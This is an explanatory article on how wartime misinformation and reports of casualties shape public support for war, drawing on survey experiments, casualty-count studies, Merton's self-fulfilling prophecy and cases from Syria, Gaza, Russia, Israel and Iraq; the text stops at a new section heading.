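# How misinformation shapes public opinion in war and can make its own claims come true

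## What do misinformation, public support and self-fulfilling prophecy mean in war?

Misinformation in war is false information about the fighting, the people who fight or the people who die. Warring states and armed groups invent some of it, and soldiers, journalists and civilians spread more of it by mistake. Researchers study it because people's beliefs about a war affect whether they support it, flee it, join it or want it to end. Some false claims help bring about what they describe, which sociologists call a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a country that wrongly believes its neighbour is about to attack may arm or strike first, and the neighbour may then attack.

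### False claims and how to recognise them

On 4 April 2017, a chemical attack killed dozens of civilians in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held Syrian town. Two days later, Syria's foreign minister, Walid Muallem, falsely claimed that the army had hit an arms depot where the Al-Nusra Front, a jihadist rebel group, kept chemical weapons. *The Problem of Factual Misinformation and Misperception in War* (Silverman, 2024) opens with this claim.

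Misinformation is false information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is the kind that someone spreads in order to deceive. If Muallem knew the truth, the press conference was disinformation. A shopkeeper who heard it on television and repeated its claims in good faith would be spreading misinformation but not disinformation. Intentions are hard to prove, especially during a war. Silverman mostly uses "misinformation" because the argument about who believes falsehoods does not depend on why the speaker told them.

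A rumour is an unconfirmed claim that passes from person to person, and it may turn out to be true. Propaganda is communication, true or false, that aims to win people to one side. For example, an army that publishes genuine photographs of its enemy's crimes is making propaganda. Censorship can mislead an audience without stating anything false. Silverman's examples include the suppression of news about British concentration camps in the Boer War and about American carpet bombing in Laos and Cambodia.

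All these terms apply to factual beliefs, which Silverman separates from moral ones. Who is winning, who bombed a hospital and how many people died there are factual matters. Whose cause is just and who deserves to win are moral judgements, which a death toll cannot prove true or false. People often move between the two without noticing, and a correction may change only the factual belief. Someone can learn that the enemy did not bomb the hospital and still think the enemy deserves to lose.

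Silverman treats a factual belief as inaccurate if it is demonstrably false or if the weight of the evidence does not support it. Russia's claim in 2014 that none of its troops were fighting in Ukraine was demonstrably false, because Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, found selfies that Russian soldiers had taken in Ukraine. The looser standard, weight of evidence, is riskier in wartime, when a claim may lack support only because nobody has reached the site yet.

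Silverman also leaves out beliefs about the future, since "we will win" may come true even for the side that is losing. Many claims that push countries towards war are forecasts of this sort, such as "they are going to attack us." Evidence can test only what such a claim implies about the present, for example whether the enemy has massed troops or issued orders.

### Why reliable facts are scarce

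Much of the evidence about a war comes from people with reasons to distort it. *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025) describes these incentives. An attacker that kills civilians risks opposition at home and sanctions abroad, especially when the violence is indiscriminate and clearly attributable to one side, as airstrikes are when only one side has an air force. The attacker therefore benefits from denying the attack or understating the death toll, and a government can use state media to do so. The side under attack may benefit from exaggerating the toll, particularly the number of children killed, because outsiders may then sympathise with it and condemn its opponent.

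Belligerents distort military losses as well. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of almost 5,000 reports from the war in Ukraine, which found that Russia under-reported its own deaths by 30% and that both sides overestimated the other's losses. Foreign newspapers do not reliably correct such distortions. Another study cited in the review found that, during the Libyan revolution of 2010–2011, media in non-democracies ignored the government's atrocities and over-reported those of the rebels, while media in democracies had the opposite bias.

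Independent reporters could settle some of these disputes if they could reach the place. Steinert and Kazenwadel list obstacles including blocked roads, destroyed bridges, damaged power grids and the danger of death. Governments can also restrict access. In October 2026, three years into the war in Gaza and more than a year into a declared ceasefire, Israel still gave foreign media no independent access to the territory (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Three years on, Israel still bars foreign journalists from entering Gaza*). The state told Israel's High Court that foreign journalists could not enter without a military escort (The Jerusalem Post, *Foreign journalists still cannot enter Gaza without military escort, Israel says*). Durgham, Othman and Massalha (2026, *Israeli restrictions on foreign press surged during election month*) counted at least ten foreign journalists whom the authorities barred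 or deported from Israel and the West Bank that month, compared with six in the previous nine months.

Such rules leave most of the reporting to local journalists, who run the greater risk. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* compares deaths from injury in the first week of the war, 7 to 14 October 2023. Eleven of about 1,900 journalists died, a rate 5.7 times that of all adults in Gaza. Because the number of deaths is small, the ratio is uncertain and could plausibly be from about 3 to 10.

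Careful counts therefore usually miss deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, records deaths from organised violence worldwide using news stories and reports from monitoring organisations, and it chooses the lower figure when in doubt. Vesco and colleagues asked the programme's coders how far the true toll was likely to be from the recorded one. For an event with one recorded death, the coders' answers implied under-reporting of around 100%, or roughly one unrecorded death for each recorded one. For an event with 100 recorded deaths, the figure was about 30%. These are expert judgements that no one has checked against a second count.

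They also cover only reported events. In Afghanistan in 2008, international news covered 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started. In Syria, the completeness of the record varied with the presence of human rights groups, so killings could appear to rise only because more of them were reported.

Gaza offers an unusually direct measurement of the gap between reported and actual deaths. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers asked one adult in each to list everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and to say who was now alive, missing or dead. They left out relatives from other households so that two families wouldn't report the same death. From the 9,729 people listed, the team estimated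 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The Gaza Ministry of Health had reported 49,090, which is 34.7% lower.

The survey has weaknesses. Fighting and movement restrictions kept interviewers out of northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, so they questioned people displaced from those places and assumed that families who had stayed behind died at similar rates. They also could not interview households with no survivors.

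The ministry belongs to a government that Hamas ran, so it had the incentive to inflate that Steinert and Kazenwadel describe, which is a good reason to check its figures. Some commentators suspected it of inflating them, but Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues (2025) note in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* that recent studies found no sign of systematic over-reporting. By the survey's estimate, the ministry undercounted deaths. Other people did overestimate them. One projection held that non-violent deaths could reach four times the number of violent ones, whereas Spagat and colleagues estimated 8,540 non-violent deaths above the normal level, about a ninth of the violent toll.

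Civilian harm means the deaths, injuries and destruction that people outside the fighting suffer, and perceived civilian harm is what an audience believes about it. Audiences can overestimate or underestimate the harm, and public opinion responds to what they perceive.

### Measuring public support

Public support for a war is the share of people who approve of starting, continuing or paying for it. Researchers usually measure it with polls, and the wording matters, because a person who opposed an invasion may still oppose a withdrawal. Polls are also poor at showing the effect of a false claim. If people who believe the enemy tortures prisoners also support the war most strongly, the belief may have caused their support, or they may have accepted the story because they already hated the enemy. Psychologists call the second process motivated reasoning, which means accepting or rejecting a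 claim because of what one already thinks of the people it concerns.

Researchers use a survey experiment to separate these possibilities. They randomly divide people into groups and give each group a different version of a text. One group might read that an airstrike destroyed a weapons store, and the other that it destroyed the store and killed twenty civilians. Everyone then answers the same question about the war. Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the added words.

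The method is limited because it measures answers to a hypothetical story rather than votes, donations or enlistments, and it does not show how many people meet such a claim in real life. Biggs (2011) points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that participants expect researchers to trick them. In one caffeine trial, a third of those who were given a placebo and told so still thought they had taken caffeine. Biggs concludes that experiments give a lower bound on what a belief can do. But a claim about a war may have less effect outside the laboratory, where it competes with rival reports and denials.

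### Merton's prophecy

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the self-fulfilling prophecy with a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank is insolvent, although it is sound, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so each withdrawal makes the next person's fear more reasonable. The queues grow, and the bank fails.

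Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". The people who spread the false claim can then cite the outcome as proof that they were right, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". In one of his examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the stockpiles grow until the expectation helps to produce the war. Merton also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. For example, a warning of invasion might prompt a defence strong enough to deter the invader.

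Biggs defined self-fulfilling prophecy more strictly. X believes that Y is aggressive and therefore attacks Y, which causes Y to attack X. At least some of those involved must also misread the sequence and think that Y was aggressive all along. The test is whether Y would have behaved differently if X had believed something else. Biggs gives the example of police who charge an unruly crowd, which then fights back. If the crowd would otherwise have gone home, the belief that it was violent fulfilled itself.

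If Y was going to attack anyway, X judged the enemy correctly, but from inside the conflict this looks the same as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Lies can also start the process. Biggs argues that a politician may knowingly provoke another state, and that this is still a self-fulfilling prophecy if the public believes the other side attacked without cause.

Merton's bank was fictional, and the history of real banks only partly supports his parable. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used historical newspapers to identify 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Sound banks suffered runs but seldom failed. Among nationally chartered banks, they found 53 runs that began with misinformation or confusion and had nothing to do with the bank's condition or the economy. Only 11% of these runs ended in failure, and the banks that failed were already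 weak or fraudulent. The surviving banks paid out, borrowed, or suspended withdrawals until examiners had confirmed that they were solvent.

If war follows a similar pattern, false claims would be most dangerous between states already close to fighting. Bank records cannot establish that, because a state under threat chooses how to respond, whereas a bank that runs out of cash has no choice about failing. Game theory offers one explanation of when fear alone would make a state strike.

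### From a false claim to the enemy's response

Put together, these ideas give a sequence in which a false claim could bring about the hostility it describes:

1. People in one country believe a false claim about another.
2. The belief raises public support for using force.
3. The government, with more support or under more pressure, threatens, arms or attacks.
4. The other country responds with the hostility that the claim described.

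Each step can fail. People may disbelieve the claim, and Silverman argues that those who live close to the fighting are the hardest to fool. They may believe it and still oppose a war. A government may ignore its public, and an enemy may back down or negotiate. If each of these four steps happened half the time, independently of the others, all four would happen one time in sixteen.

A claim can do harm without completing the sequence. Late in the Second World War, Nazi lies about continuing success helped sustain German support for the fighting, as Silverman notes, but they did not make the success real. Other claims may lower support, as when people hear that their own army has massacred civilians. A false report can also lead to an attack without involving the public, because a leader who believes it may order the attack without persuading anybody else.

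The enemy's response is the hardest step to establish. Experimenters can show two groups different stories, but they cannot run the same crisis with and without the false claim. Evidence for this step has to come from historical cases in which the enemy's records show its intentions before the first move.

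## Do governments need public support to fight a war?

A government can start a war that most of its people oppose and keep fighting long after they want it to end. Public support still matters if it changes what leaders decide, whom voters elect or how many people are willing to fight. A false claim that persuades the public to support a war could affect the war in any of these ways.

Polls alone cannot show whether public opinion influences a leader's decision to go to war. Leaders who want a war usually campaign for it, so support may rise before the first attack because the campaign worked. Some political scientists have therefore run experiments in which they tell politicians different things about public opinion and ask what they would do.

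### How politicians respond to polls

For *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) surveyed current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in the summer of 2015. They wrote to 288 people who had served since 1996, and 87 answered. About three-quarters of those who answered were former members, and 43% had been ministers or deputy ministers.

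The members read about an imaginary crisis. Ten armed terrorists come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to take civilians hostage. The army catches some, but the others escape back into Lebanon, and several soldiers are wounded. The government considers sending planes and special forces to attack the terrorists' bases, and the security establishment is divided. One randomly chosen group read that more than 75% of voters wanted the attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, while the other read that more than 75% opposed it and that citizens were demonstrating against it.

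Support for the attack was 16 percentage points higher in the group that read about a public that favoured it. With about 43 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The sample also leaned left. According to the study's supplementary information, left-wing parties made up 40% of the sample but 26% of the people the researchers wanted to reach, while religious parties made up 4% instead of 17%.

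Other experiments have found effects of about the same size, which makes the Israeli result more credible. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia showed British members of parliament poll results on military patrols in the South China Sea, and support for the patrols was 19 points higher among those who learned that the public was in favour. Erik Lin-Greenberg found a 15-point difference among American military officers considering an operation in Somalia.

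*Atomic Responsiveness* extends the method to nuclear weapons. In it, 103 British members of parliament, 406 British government employees and 420 American ones imagined advising their country's leader. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of their troops with chemical weapons. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it. Reading that the public supported a strike, rather than opposed it, raised the share who were likely to advise one from 19% to 35% among the members of parliament, from 26% to 42% among the British employees and from 34% to 57% among the American ones. In another scenario, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, and the poll made a clear difference only among the British employees. Public opinion may matter less once an enemy has done something that seems to require a particular response.

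Public opinion had a good chance of influencing decisions in these experiments. The polls were lopsided, and in the Israeli and nuclear scenarios the government's advisers disagreed, so the public's view could tip the balance. Participants also knew what the public thought, whereas real leaders often have to guess and can guess badly. In seven rounds of surveys between 2004 and 2024, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, and its partners asked foreign policy professionals, including officials, academics and journalists, to estimate what Americans believed. The professionals consistently underestimated public support for American engagement abroad.

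Officials' false beliefs about their own public, like false beliefs about the enemy, may change decisions in war. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia. Cori Dauber, a communication scholar, argues that officials acted because they expected the public to turn against the mission, although polls at the time found Americans more willing to continue than the White House assumed.

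### Elections, threats and recruits

Politicians may follow the public because they fear losing office. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo asked the Knesset members what would happen to a government that went to war against strong public opposition, or that refused a war the public strongly wanted. The outcomes they asked about were a fall in the polls, trouble passing other policies, lost seats at the next election and the fall of the government. Members expected that defying the public would do a government serious political damage.

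Voters can also shape policy by electing leaders who already agree with them. To test whether security policy affects votes, the same researchers surveyed 1,067 Israelis in March 2016 and 1,420 Americans in April 2017. Each person compared four pairs of invented parties (in Israel) or candidates (in the United States). The researchers randomly varied the parties' and candidates' positions on security, the economy and religion, along with details such as the leader's gender and experience. The table below shows how many percentage points support fell when a party or candidate moved from a voter's own extreme position to the opposite extreme.

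| Voter's own position | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely dovish | 37 | 32 |
| Definitely hawkish | 42 | 18 |
| Definitely socialist | 28 | 22 |
| Definitely capitalist | 10 | 34 |
| Religion should have no role in public life | 37 | 36 |
| Religion should have a large role | 35 | 32 |

Security policy mattered about as much as the other two issues, and far more than personal qualities. In Israel, a party led by a former senior officer gained less than three points over one whose leader had done only compulsory service.

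A table of invented parties draws voters' attention to security, which has to compete with other issues in a real campaign. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch think tank, monitored 188 public statements by Israeli politicians between April and June 2026, a few months before an election and shortly after Israel had gone to war with Iran. The war came up in 19% of them. The most common subject, at 30%, was whether ultra-Orthodox men should have to serve in the army.

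Leaders can also limit their own choices by making threats. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, asks what makes a military threat credible when the leader may be bluffing. The political scientist James Fearon gave an influential answer in 1994, arguing that voters punish leaders who threaten in public and then back down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. Because a bluff could lose a leader votes, an enemy has more reason to take a public threat seriously.

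Survey experiments support part of this theory. Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a hypothetical president who made a threat and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later found that some people objected to the broken promise, while others objected to the threat of force itself. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, who examined historical crises, doubt that backing down does leaders much political harm, because leaders tend to keep their threats vague and voters care more about the outcome than about consistency. If it does harm them, a leader who has threatened war over a false report may find it hard to withdraw the threat even after the report is disproved.

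An enemy can also use polls to judge what a government will do. In a third scenario of *Atomic Responsiveness*, Pakistan has used nuclear weapons against Indian forces, and participants judged whether India's prime minister would want to respond with nuclear weapons. Among British government employees, 58% thought so after reading that most Indians opposed it, and 83% after reading that most supported it. Public support may therefore make a threat more effective, or convince the other side that an attack is coming.

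A long war also needs soldiers, and if a government conscripts them, they and their families can organise against it. *The Paradox of Recruitment*, a comparison of six cases from the United States and Israel, concludes that states that rely more on compulsion are more sensitive to their soldiers' well-being. By this argument, a government with a volunteer army is less constrained. Civilians also care what soldiers think. In survey experiments in France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, people supported an operation more when they believed the soldiers favoured it, partly because they expected willing soldiers to fight better.

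### Deaths among a country's own soldiers

The political scientist John Mueller compared polls on the Korean and Vietnam wars in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). He found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. This relationship is logarithmic, so support falls as much when casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Each early casualty therefore reduces support much more than each later one. Vietnam provoked far more protest than Korea, but support for the two wars declined in a similar way.

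Mueller's measure, total casualties, can only rise as a war goes on, so some of the decline in support may come from weariness, lack of progress or criticism by politicians. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued, from polls and survey experiments about Iraq, that Americans will tolerate losses if they expect to win. Beliefs about whether the war was right also mattered, but expected success mattered most. If they are correct, a government gains more support by falsely claiming to be winning than by hiding deaths.

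Motivated reasoning complicates this explanation, because people who already support a war may be more willing to believe that it is going well. In 2004, the political scientist Adam Berinsky found that many Americans did not know how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq, and that telling them the correct number hardly changed their support for the war.

The evidence that deaths affect public opinion is stronger where researchers can compare people interviewed before and after a loss. *Losing on the Home Front?* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) studied nine countries with troops in Afghanistan, comparing people whom pollsters happened to interview before the death of one of their country's soldiers with people interviewed after it. Deaths increased both news coverage of Afghanistan and demands for withdrawal. When a major sporting event took place around the same time, the deaths got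 less coverage and had less effect on opinion. Deaths evidently matter most when the public hears about them, which gives governments a reason to hide them, as Russia does when it understates its losses in Ukraine.

A government can lose public support even when its country is defending itself, though casualties might matter less then because a war at the border is harder to abandon than a foreign expedition. *War and Politics* (2019) examines the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise and more than 2,200 Israeli soldiers died in three weeks. Prime Minister Golda Meir's popularity fell by more than 19 percentage points, and support for the governing party fell by more than 10. Voters may have blamed the government for failing to foresee the attack as much as for the deaths. Her party still won the election two months after the war, but she resigned the following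 April amid protests.

Leaders can limit political opposition to a war by putting fewer soldiers at risk. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* describes their task as convincing the public that a war's benefits and chance of victory outweigh its casualties and financial cost. Drones reduce casualties among a country's own soldiers, but deaths among foreign civilians may still turn people against the war.

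Voters also consider more than a war's cost. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked Americans and Britons about military strikes on a foreign country, describing it to some as a democracy and to others as an otherwise identical autocracy. People were substantially less willing to attack the democracy, mainly because it seemed less threatening and attacking it seemed less moral. Expectations of cost or failure explained much less. Claims about an enemy's character and intentions, true or false, are directly relevant to judgments of both threat and morality.

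### When the public follows its leaders

Berinsky's *In Time of War* argues that most people know little about a distant conflict and adopt the position of the party they trust. When leaders of both parties agree, the public is united behind the war, and when they disagree, opinion divides along party lines. If this is right, politicians who consult the polls are partly seeing the effect of their own statements, and a false claim moves opinion mainly when trusted politicians repeat it.

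Generals can influence the public as well. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) used nearly 12,000 interviews to compare Americans who learned what senior officers thought with Americans who did not. Learning the officers' views shifted people's answers slightly, but only under certain conditions. In an earlier report, *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) warned that politicians might start seeking public endorsements from officers, which would politicise the army.

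A crisis can produce support quickly. Mueller called the jump in a president's popularity after a dramatic international event "rally round the flag". In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% two weeks later. One explanation is patriotism. Another, from the political scientist Richard Brody, is that opposition leaders stop criticising the president, so the public hears only one side.

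Such support usually fades, but decisions made during the surge can outlast it. In *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, Maxey (2025) describes how early enthusiasm for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq allowed the government to expand presidential power and restrict civil liberties. Maxey points out that these changes could have long-term consequences even if the support did not last. By 2006 most Americans thought that invading Iraq had been a mistake, and President Bush's party lost control of Congress that November. Two months later he announced that he would send more troops, and American forces stayed in Iraq until the end of 2011.

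War does not always rally the public behind its government. Support for the Israeli government fell sharply after Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 (Wojnarowicz, 2025, *The political scene in Israel a year before the Knesset elections*). Reichman University's *United in War, Divided over the Government* attributes this to deep political division and to the many citizens who blamed the government for the disaster. Israelis were angry with the enemy and backed military action, but this did not make them trust their leaders. Poll support for a war and for the government can therefore move in opposite directions.

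The two bodies of evidence are compatible. In the experiments, researchers randomly chose which poll each politician saw, whereas in real life leaders help create the opinion they respond to. The public probably limits leaders most when the parties disagree and the war's toll is already visible, and least in the first weeks of a war.

### Russia since 2022

An autocrat who does not face fair elections may still worry about protest, desertion and rivals within the elite. Public opinion is also harder to measure in an autocracy. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia made spreading "false information" about its army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. That month the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 81% of Russians supported the actions of the armed forces. The figure has mostly stayed above 70% since.

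Frightened people may give pollsters the safe answer, so researchers use a list experiment. One randomly chosen group sees a list of unrelated policies and reports how many they support, without saying which. Another group does the same with the war added to the list. Nobody reveals a view on the war, but the difference between the two averages estimates support for it. If the first group supports 1.5 items on average and the second 2.0, about half of the people support the war.

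Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub ran such an experiment online in April 2022. When asked directly, 68% of respondents said they supported the war, but the list method gave an estimate of 53%. Taken at face value, the gap means that about one in seven of the Russians surveyed hid that they did not support the war.

The list may exaggerate the gap. Timothy Frye and three colleagues used the same method to estimate Vladimir Putin's popularity between 2020 and 2022, and got estimates 10 to 20 points below those from ordinary polls. They then tested lists with items that nobody had a reason to lie about, and those estimates also came out too low. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they could not be certain. Neither method covers people who refuse to talk to pollsters.

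People can also approve of the army without wanting to go on fighting. In September 2022 Putin ordered the call-up of 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of people left Russia. In Levada's polls, the share of Russians who wanted to continue the military action fell from 44% in September to 36% in October, while the share who preferred peace talks rose from 48% to 57%. The government then relied mainly on volunteers, whom it attracted with high pay, and did not announce a second mass call-up in the following years. This suggests it expected another call-up to hurt it politically, although relying on volunteers may also have had military advantages.

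By August 2025 the share of Russians who wanted talks had reached 66%, while 27% wanted to continue the war, yet 78% still supported the army's actions. Russia kept fighting. It didn't need a majority in favour of continuing the war as long as enough men signed military contracts and few people protested.

### Israeli opinion and the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Just before the attack, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israeli Voice Index* (2026), 53% of Jewish Israelis supported direct Israeli involvement in an American attack, up five points from January, and 41% preferred that Israel not take part directly. Right after the bombing began, 93% of Jewish Israelis and 26% of Arab citizens supported the operation.

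Some of the 40-point rise among Jews probably reflects a rally, and some of it reflects a change in the question, since people chose between joining and holding back before the war but judged an operation already under way afterwards. The later decline calls for the same caution. Jewish Insider's *Three out of four Jewish Israelis back the war* reported a fall of 15 points since the first week, based on an Israel Democracy Institute survey of 756 people between 22 and 26 March. That survey was the first in the series in which people were asked whether the war should continue, instead of whether they supported it.

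Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gained little from this support. In the first post-attack poll reported by The Times of Israel, his party, Likud, rose from 27 to 31 of the 120 seats in parliament, but mainly by taking seats from its allies. In a poll reported by The Jerusalem Post, Likud gained one seat, compared with four in the first week of the 2021 operation in Gaza. About ten days into the war, Reichman University found that 54% of Israelis thought personal considerations had played at least some part in Netanyahu's decision to attack. By July, a poll put former army chief Gadi Eisenkot's new party ahead of Likud by 23 seats to 21 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

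These figures show little sign that public opinion drove the decision to attack. The government went to war when just over half of Jewish Israelis wanted to take part, and support became nearly unanimous afterwards. A hostile public might have prevented the attack, but polls cannot show whether it would have.

In the autumn of 2025, two years into the war in Gaza, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War* survey found that 66% of Israelis thought it was time to end the war. A majority, 53%, had already thought so a year earlier, but the war had continued. The ceasefire came in October 2025, under a plan that the American president, Donald Trump, had pressed on both sides. When the institute asked Israelis who had more influence over their country's security decisions, almost twice as many named the United States as named their own government.

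## How do reports of civilian harm change support for a war?

When an airstrike kills civilians, the reaction depends on who hears about it. People in the attacking country may support the war less, and people in a country that sides with the victims may want their government to do more to help. People living under the bombing may turn against the attacker, or excuse it if they already favoured that side. Most research on these reactions uses real events or invented stories that participants accept for the sake of the experiment. It therefore also gives a rough idea of what a false report could do if people believed it.

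### Deaths caused by a country's own forces

For decades, research on casualties and public opinion was almost entirely about soldiers. The few polls that mentioned foreign civilians suggested a large effect. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, for example, found that support for a military action was 17 percentage points lower when the question added that it would kill 2,000 civilians. Johns and Davies argue in *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (2019) that such questions are too blunt, because they give people an argument against the war just before asking about it. Their study instead included the death toll as one detail among several in longer stories.

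They ran four experiments in 2010, two in both the United States and Britain and two in Britain only. In the first, the government wants to bomb factories that another country is using for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some participants read an expert's estimate that the strikes would kill about 100 civilians, some read an estimate of 3,000, and some read no estimate. In the second, the target is Iran's nuclear facility at Bushehr, and the estimate is 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 deaths. More than 2,000 people in each country rated their support for the strikes from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly support). The table shows how much each estimated death toll changed the average rating.

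| Story | Expected civilian deaths | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weapons factories (compared with no estimate) | 100 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| | 3,000 | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Iran's nuclear facility (compared with 50 deaths) | 500 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| | 5,000 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| | 50,000 | −0.36 | −0.52 |

Support fell modestly as the expected death toll rose. Among British respondents, the effect of 100 deaths was too small to distinguish from chance, and even 50,000 deaths lowered support by only about half a point in Britain and a third of a point in the United States. Other considerations did not matter much more. Telling people that the strikes would delay Iran's programme by ten years instead of one raised support by 0.17 points in the United States and 0.27 in Britain.

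Support was lower at 500 deaths than at 50, changed little between 500 and 5,000, and fell again at 50,000. If real reports have the same effect, an error of a third in a large death toll, like the one in Gaza, would hardly affect opinion in the attacking country. A claim that turned 50 deaths into 500 would affect it more, but both errors would matter less than governments' efforts to dispute the numbers suggest.

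Average support was about the same however the victims were described, although the researchers had expected the description to matter. In the Iran story, some people read about "civilian casualties" and others about ordinary Iranians. Some of the British participants read about innocent people, many of them women and children. The expected deaths also lowered support by similar amounts whichever country the victims lived in, even though Americans were more willing to bomb a Muslim country than a Christian one and Britons were more willing to bomb a dictatorship than a democracy.

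In the third experiment, which used stronger material, 1,910 Britons read a newspaper story about a British airstrike in the Middle East that had killed either 10 or 100 civilians. The story described one of the dead, who was a 35-year-old man, a 35-year-old woman or a two-year-old boy. Some versions included a photograph of this person, either healthy before the strike or injured after it. People thought the strike less justifiable when it had killed 100 civilians, but they did not feel clearly more uncomfortable. They felt more uncomfortable when they read about the woman than when they read about the man, but they thought the strike equally justifiable. Those who saw a photograph of a healthy victim were slightly less uncomfortable than those who saw no photograph.

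Johns and Davies conclude that most people count civilian deaths against the war, and that sympathy for a particular victim does little to change their overall judgement. The weak effect of sympathy surprised them, since psychologists have often shown that one identifiable victim attracts more help than a statistic. They suggest that the public may see foreigners in a war zone as so different from itself that a few personal details create little empathy, or that the photographs in their experiment may have been too mild. The experiment cannot rule out that a more shocking picture, genuine or fake, would change people's support.

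In the fourth experiment, Johns and Davies told 2,605 Britons that a military intervention would kill between 5 and 5,000 people, on a ten-step scale, and that the dead would be either British service personnel or local civilians. They estimated that each step lowered support by 0.09 points if the dead were British and by about 0.05 if they were foreign civilians, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. People did not object more to civilian deaths when the intervention was meant to protect civilians from their own government than when it was meant to secure oil supplies.

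These experiments gave participants a clear number from a credible expert, which is rare in real life. When Johns and Davies searched the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* for 2003 to 2011, they found that articles on Iraq mentioned civilian deaths less often than the deaths of American and allied soldiers, although far more civilians died. The articles also often left out the number of civilians killed, or reported that officials disputed it. The experiments therefore show how much opinion could change if people knew the toll, and it may have changed less during the Iraq War.

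### Amiriyah and Abu Ghraib

On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. Several hundred civilians, many of them children, were sheltering inside, and most died. The United States said the bunker was a military command post. RAND (2007), an American research organisation, notes that Iraqi forces took journalists to the sites of alleged civilian deaths and tried to get as much coverage as possible.

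One poll found that 92% of Americans had heard about the bombing, but polls on the war showed no fall in support. The protests were small. Two days after the attack, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a sit-in of about 50 people at the Pentagon.

Thirteen years later, Americans reacted very differently to another case of harm. In April 2004, CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The political scientists Erik Voeten and Paul Brewer found statistically significant drops in support for the war and for President Bush's handling of it after the scandal. Heavy fighting in Fallujah and against a Shia militia may have caused some of the drop, since it made that April the deadliest month for American troops since the invasion.

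The state of the war may explain much of the contrast. In February 1991 the United States was winning quickly with few losses, but by April 2004 many Americans had begun to doubt that it was winning at all. The harm was also different, because officials could present Amiriyah as a tragic result of attacking a military target, while the soldiers at Abu Ghraib had plainly meant to hurt and humiliate their prisoners.

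Experiments by Stephen Roblin, in a Cornell dissertation summarised in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, suggest that this second difference matters. Roblin ran six survey experiments, two with nationally representative samples of Americans, and varied whether a strike killed civilians by accident, as a foreseeable side effect or on purpose. Support for the use of force was highest when the deaths were accidental and lowest when they were intentional. People objected to the deaths even when the strike was militarily effective, although its effectiveness influenced how strongly they objected. Roblin argues that Americans judge their army by the same moral intuitions they apply to anyone who hurts a bystander, and that few apply the laws of war.

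People's support for a strike also depends on who they think it will kill. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2021), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked participants whether a military pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian. More than twice as many approved when nobody knew who the bystander was, even though that person might have been just as innocent.

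Besides understating the death toll, a government that wants to limit the loss of public support can therefore describe the deaths as an accident or cast doubt on whether the victims were civilians. Syria took the first approach when it blamed the deaths in Khan Shaykhun on a rebel arms depot.

### How many deaths Americans will accept

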